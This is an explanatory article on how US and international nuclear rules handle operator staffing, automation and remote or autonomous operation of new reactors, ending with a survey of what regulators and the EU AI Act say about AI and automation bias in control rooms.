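US rules also require that operators be able to manually start each protective action that the plant starts automatically. The requirement comes from IEEE 603, a safety-system standard that the NRC has made binding. The manual controls must be in the control room, take few separate movements and depend on as little equipment as possible. Once started, a protective action must run to completion, and an operator must take a deliberate step to return the equipment to normal. Like the British rule, these requirements make it easier to add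 protection than to remove it.

A manual switch is little help against a software fault if its signal passes through the same software. Since 1993, NRC policy has therefore called for separate displays and controls that let the crew start the most important safety functions if a digital protection system fails. The displays give the crew information that the faulty system has not processed.

The IAEA's safety requirements for plant design similarly call for urgent actions to be automated and protected from mistaken overrides. They also call for designers to give operators the information they need to see what the automatic actions have done. Each country decides whether to make these standards binding.

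### Testing the crew and the control room together

NRC staff review new control rooms using the guide NUREG-0711 (Revision 3, 2012). Its 12 elements run from lessons learned at earlier plants, through function allocation and staffing, to monitoring crew performance once the plant is running. The IAEA's 2019 guide, SSG-51, covers many of the same topics for an international audience and treats human factors as part of the design from the start.

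The last major test before a control room enters service is integrated system validation. Crews run realistic events on a simulator that reproduces the finished control room, with its procedures and planned staffing. Morrow and Hughes Green, both psychologists at the NRC, explain in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear* (2026) that the test should confirm that workload, task performance and critical actions stay within acceptable limits.

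NUREG-0711 recommends testing crews on events in which they have to start a safety function by hand, monitor an important automatic system or cope with failed instruments. The applicant sets the pass criteria in advance. A criterion might be that every crew restores feedwater within 20 minutes, or that no crew isolates a healthy steam generator.

Such a test is good at finding a display that confuses most crews, but like the Halden experiments it can easily miss a rarer problem. If one crew in ten would fail a scenario and the applicant tests six crews, the flawed design would pass more than half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Testing more crews would help, and so would harder scenarios, in which a weakness shows up more often. The test also can't show whether crews notice wrong advice unless some of the advice they get is wrong.

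### Three operators for twelve reactors

The American company NuScale designed a station in which one control room runs up to 12 small reactors, and used simulator tests to justify a much smaller crew than the usual rules would suggest.

| Arrangement | Reactors in one control room | Minimum licensed operators |
|---|---|---|
| Part 50, one reactor | 1 | 4 |
| Part 50, two reactors | 2 | 5 |
| NuScale's first plan | up to 12 | 6 |
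| NuScale's plan approved in 2021 | up to 12 | 3 |

NuScale's case began with the reactor design. Each reactor sits inside a steel containment vessel in a shared pool of water. If the power fails, valves move to their safe positions and natural circulation carries the heat into the pool without pumps. The company's analysis of the accidents the design must cover did not rely on any operator action. Its wider risk analysis identified two important operator actions, both of which add water after several automatic features have failed.

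NuScale then tested crews on a simulator of the 12-reactor control room, using demanding scenarios with trouble on more than one reactor. It judged the crews on whether they completed the important tasks in time, and also assessed their workload and situation awareness. The NRC first accepted the plan for six operators, then approved a minimum of two senior operators and one reactor operator. It also agreed that NuScale could operate without a shift technical advisor, a precedent that the NRC (2026) acknowledges in its responses to public comments on the new rule, Part 53.

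A rough calculation shows why so few people might be enough. Suppose each of the 12 reactors trips once a year, at random, and each trip occupies the crew for an hour. The chance that another reactor trips within that hour is about 11/8,760, or 0.13 per cent. With 12 trips a year, two would overlap about once in 66 years.

But an earthquake or a grid failure could trip all 12 reactors at once, leaving the three operators with 12 sets of automatic actions to verify. If each set took one operator five minutes and all three did nothing else, the checks would take 20 minutes. That delay is acceptable only because the passive cooling is designed to keep the reactors safe in the meantime. The case for a three-person crew therefore depends on the passive cooling as much as on the simulator results, and no NuScale station has yet operated to confirm either.

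### Part 53 and the plant that needs no operator in an accident

NuScale had to argue for an exception to rules written for large reactors. Applicants who use Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026, do not have to follow the fixed crew table. They propose their own staffing plan, and the NRC decides whether to approve it. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* notes that applicants can still use the older rules.

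Part 53 also creates a class of plant called a "self-reliant-mitigation facility". The conditions, set out in eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, amount to the following:

- The plant meets its safety criteria without human action to control an accident.
- The risk analysis shows the same for the full range of events that the applicant has to consider.
- The function allocation gives people no function that safety depends on.
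- Credible human errors cannot disable the safety features, and equipment failures do not create a need to operate them by hand.
- Defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, needs no important human action.

The last condition is looser than in the draft. One commenter objected that the draft seemed to require every layer of protection to work without people, which would be nearly impossible. The NRC agreed and changed the wording so that people may still provide an extra layer, as long as the plant has enough protection without it.

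Industry commenters also wanted a plant to qualify if it needed no human action for 72 hours. The NRC refused, because lasting a fixed period without help does not show that the plant has reached a safe final state. A plant that needs someone to refill a cooling tank on the fourth day would not qualify unless it had already reached that state.

Another commenter asked the NRC to list digital software and controls as a way to meet the fourth condition. The NRC refused this too, saying that the condition requires highly robust protection against human error. But it told a different commenter that applicants may meet the conditions through automation, the plant's inherent characteristics or other means. Software could therefore still qualify, though a designer would probably have to show that a wrong setting or a faulty update could not disable it. That would be especially hard for a learning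 system, which has no complete specification to check it against.

"Generally licensed reactor operators" run a self-reliant plant. The rule itself grants the licence to anyone who holds the job and completes the approved training and examination.

| | Individually licensed operator | Generally licensed operator |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | NRC decides on each application | Comes with the job and the training |
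| Medical requirements | Yes | No |
| Examinations | NRC approves each one beforehand | NRC approves the process |
| Staying in practice | Simulator time does not count | Simulator time can count |
| Manual shutdown | Immediate, from the operator's location | The same |

The NRC estimated that a plant would save about $2 million by using generally licensed operators. New York's state energy authority objected and wanted these operators to have licences and medical standards similar to those of other operators. The NRC replied that people with no part in the plant's safety functions need less oversight.

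### Where does the operator have to be?

Part 53 does not require operators to be near the reactor. The draft rule required an immediate shutdown control only at self-reliant plants, but a commenter pointed out that operators at other plants might also be off site. The NRC extended the requirement to both kinds, so operators must be able to shut down the reactor manually even where the safety analysis does not rely on it.

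A remote operator can use the shutdown control only while the communications link is working. A link that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. If its failures were independent of the reactor's, the operator would lose the shutdown control in only 1 of every 1,000 emergencies. But a storm or cyberattack could break the link and disturb the plant at the same time, which would make that figure much higher. The plant could shut itself down whenever it lost contact, which would reduce the risk but cause needless shutdowns.

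One person may also hold licences for several plants, even at different sites if one company runs them all. Morrow and Hughes Green warn that these operators may act on the wrong reactor, and that people may hesitate or give conflicting instructions if it isn't clear who is in charge. A commenter asked the NRC to require a single manager on each shift with authority over all operations. The NRC considered that too restrictive and will judge each plant's division of roles during its review.

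Another commenter described a plant in which an unlicensed person would choose a normal operating state and automation would determine how to reach it. The NRC said this might be acceptable if the person did not operate the reactor controls directly and a licensed operator monitored the plant during any action that could affect the chain reaction. The licensed operator would then check both the unlicensed person's choice and how the automation carried it out.

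### What Part 57 would add for microreactors

Part 57 would go further for the smallest plants. NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposed it in May for designs ranging from a few kilowatts to tens of megawatts. An executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rule. The NRC has since finished a different rule, on reusing safety data from government reactor projects, which it called the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. This suggests that Part 57 was still a proposal at that point, so its terms could change.

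To qualify, a design would have to meet two limits, according to the National Law Review. The radiation dose at the site boundary in an accident could not exceed 1 rem, roughly what an American receives from natural sources in three years. The reactor could not contain more than 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium. A plant that could stay within the dose limit without operator action could use generally licensed operators.

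The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* lists off-site and autonomous operation among the things applicants could include. But the NRC also asked the public whether to allow such operation at low-consequence plants, and what extra requirements it would need. The agency expects this kind of operation to be a "paradigm shift" for the industry and for itself.

The proposal also covers plants where operators might go long periods without having to work the reactor controls by hand. Each company would need a programme to keep its operators proficient, though it could train them on something simpler than a full replica of the control room. The NRC expects that automation could let some plants run with 10 to 40 per cent of the staff of a large one. It notes that people would then work alone more often, with fewer colleagues to check their work or notice that they were unfit for it, and proposes observing them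 by live video where necessary.

### Can physics replace the check?

Developers and the NRC have a strong argument for doing without the human check when the reactor is small. A day after shutdown, a reactor that made 10 megawatts of heat is producing about 50 kilowatts, as much as 25 household heaters. The large reactor described earlier is producing about 20 megawatts. Metal walls and the surrounding air may be able to remove the small reactor's heat indefinitely, so no one would have to start a pump or verify a decision. An operator could add little and might do harm by interfering.

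Another argument for the proposal is that rules should match the danger. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* supports it on those grounds, provided that it works as intended. Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57* reports an NRC official as saying that the risk from these plants would be closer to that of research and test reactors. If a microreactor needed the crew of a large plant, its electricity would also probably be too expensive to sell. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that NRC officials expect Part 53 to bring design approval within 18 months and perhaps halve the cost of an application.

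The argument depends on the plant being in the state its designers assumed. Maintenance can change that state without anyone noticing. At Three Mile Island, two valves on the emergency feedwater lines were closed when the accident began, probably because workers had not reopened them after a test two days earlier. The pumps started automatically but could deliver no water. After eight minutes, an operator found the closed valves and opened them, correcting a fault that the automatic equipment had not corrected. The President's Commission thought the delay made little difference to the damage.

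Numbers matter as well, because a rare mistake becomes less rare in a large fleet. Suppose workers service a cooling valve once a year, leave it closed 1 time in 1,000, and discover the mistake at a test three months later. The valve is then wrongly closed for a fraction

0.001 × 0.25 = 0.00025

of the time. If a reactor needs that cooling once a year, it will fail to get it about once in 4,000 years. Among 1,000 such reactors it would happen about once every four years. A person who checked the flow and corrected nine failures in ten would stretch that to 40 years. So would a tenfold improvement in maintenance, which is the alternative that a self-reliant plant has to rely on.

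Part 53's fourth condition addresses this problem by covering errors that disable safety features. The best solution is to design the plant without the valve, so that nobody can leave it closed. Otherwise the designer can lock the valve open or prevent the reactor from starting unless a sensor confirms that the valve is open. Much then depends on which errors the analysts consider credible. They may dismiss an error because it has never happened, even though the plant is new and there has been little time for it to happen.

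The dose limit in Part 57 offers some protection against such misjudgements. If analysts assume that all the cooling fails and the dose still stays below 1 rem, a closed valve would ruin a reactor without seriously harming anyone outside. But applicants could choose between two methods of estimating the dose. One assumes a deliberately severe accident. The other leaves out assumptions that the analysts consider unrealistic or too cautious, so it relies more on their judgement.

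A design that tolerates honest mistakes may not tolerate sabotage. Part 53 lets plants rely on police or other armed responders from outside. With few staff on site, there may be nobody to notice that someone has moved a valve. If the plant is operated remotely, an attacker could also use the link to falsify readings and block the operator's commands. A shutdown mechanism at the reactor that works without the link would reduce this risk, as would an independent set of readings.

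Morrow and Hughes Green distinguish plants where a person can only order a shutdown from plants where a person may have to deal with conditions that nobody anticipated. Ordering a shutdown requires one reliable control, but dealing with unanticipated conditions requires knowledge of the plant and practice in running it, which people lose when the automation does nearly everything. It would be a mistake to count a person as a layer of defence in those conditions unless the company trains and equips them to respond.

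Fewer checks by operators also make the regulator's review more important. In *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), the attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia object that Part 57 would let applicants choose many of their own standards for largely untested designs. They want the NRC to set explicit technical criteria for each type of reactor, and to slow down if it doesn't yet know enough to do so. They do not discuss operators, but their objection matters more if nobody at the plant is there to catch what the reviewers missed.

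Under Part 57, later applicants for the same design could treat as closed any questions the NRC had already settled. That saves much repeated work, but an error in the first review could pass into every copy. The NRC aims to issue some licences within 6 to 12 months of accepting an application. FedScoop reports that the agency is losing staff at an unusual rate, and that Bradley Crowell, one of its commissioners, told Congress that the most experienced people were leaving. Reviewers, like operators, can verify only a limited amount of work, and their workload may exceed that limit.

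Physical processes can replace the crew's check at a plant whose cooling system has few parts that can fail and whose worst accident would do little harm. The case for removing the check is much weaker if "no human action" means that software acts instead, because someone still has to detect the software's errors.

### What nuclear regulators have said about AI

No country has detailed rules for AI in reactor control rooms. In September 2024 the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. Its main idea is that the necessary safeguards depend on how serious the consequences of a failure would be and how much the AI does without a person. An AI that adjusts feedwater by itself needs far more safeguards than one that searches documents and has an engineer check the results. The regulators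 expect developers to apply existing good practice in safety engineering and human factors, and the paper creates no new legal duties.

The two factors may not change together. Having a person approve the AI's output lowers its autonomy on paper, but it hardly limits the harm from an error if the person approves nearly everything. A regulator who gives credit for the human check therefore needs evidence of how often the check catches errors.

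In October 2024 the NRC published a study of how well its existing guidance fits AI. One gap it identified was "implied manual actions", where guidance rests on the unstated assumption that a person will do something. If the guidance is to "verify" a reading, for instance, it may be unclear whether software could do so. A company can easily overlook this question when it automates a procedure one step at a time.

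ONR has no separate rules for AI. The British duty to keep reducing risk applies whatever technology a company uses, so it does not rule out AI. But the company has to make a convincing safety case for a system whose failure rate it may be unable to measure, so it will often be easier to limit what the AI can do and base the case on conventional protection.

The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, examined AI in its RegLab project and concluded in 2026 that explainability alone is not enough for uses with high safety significance. This agrees with the experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. An explanation may help an engineer find a fault during development, but a safety case also needs test results, known limits and protection that works when the AI fails.

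### Does the EU's AI Act reach the reactor?

Unlike most laws, the European Union's AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it safely.

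The Act counts AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. This probably includes AI that helps protect a reactor at a power station, although the Act does not mention reactors. A tool that only searches documents would probably fall outside it. AI that makes small adjustments to power is harder to classify, because it depends on whether a failure could endanger people or whether separate equipment would prevent that. Nuclear safety law would apply in every case.

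These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's institutions agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply.

Making people aware of automation bias is unlikely to achieve much by itself. In Skitka's experiment, telling participants that they had to verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference to their errors. The power to reverse or stop the system is more useful, provided the crew has the time and separate evidence to know when to use it.

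Stopping an AI safely also requires a backup controller, not just a button, when the process it controls has to continue. If a crew switches off an AI that controls feedwater, for example, a conventional controller has to take over at once, and the crew needs to see that it has done so.
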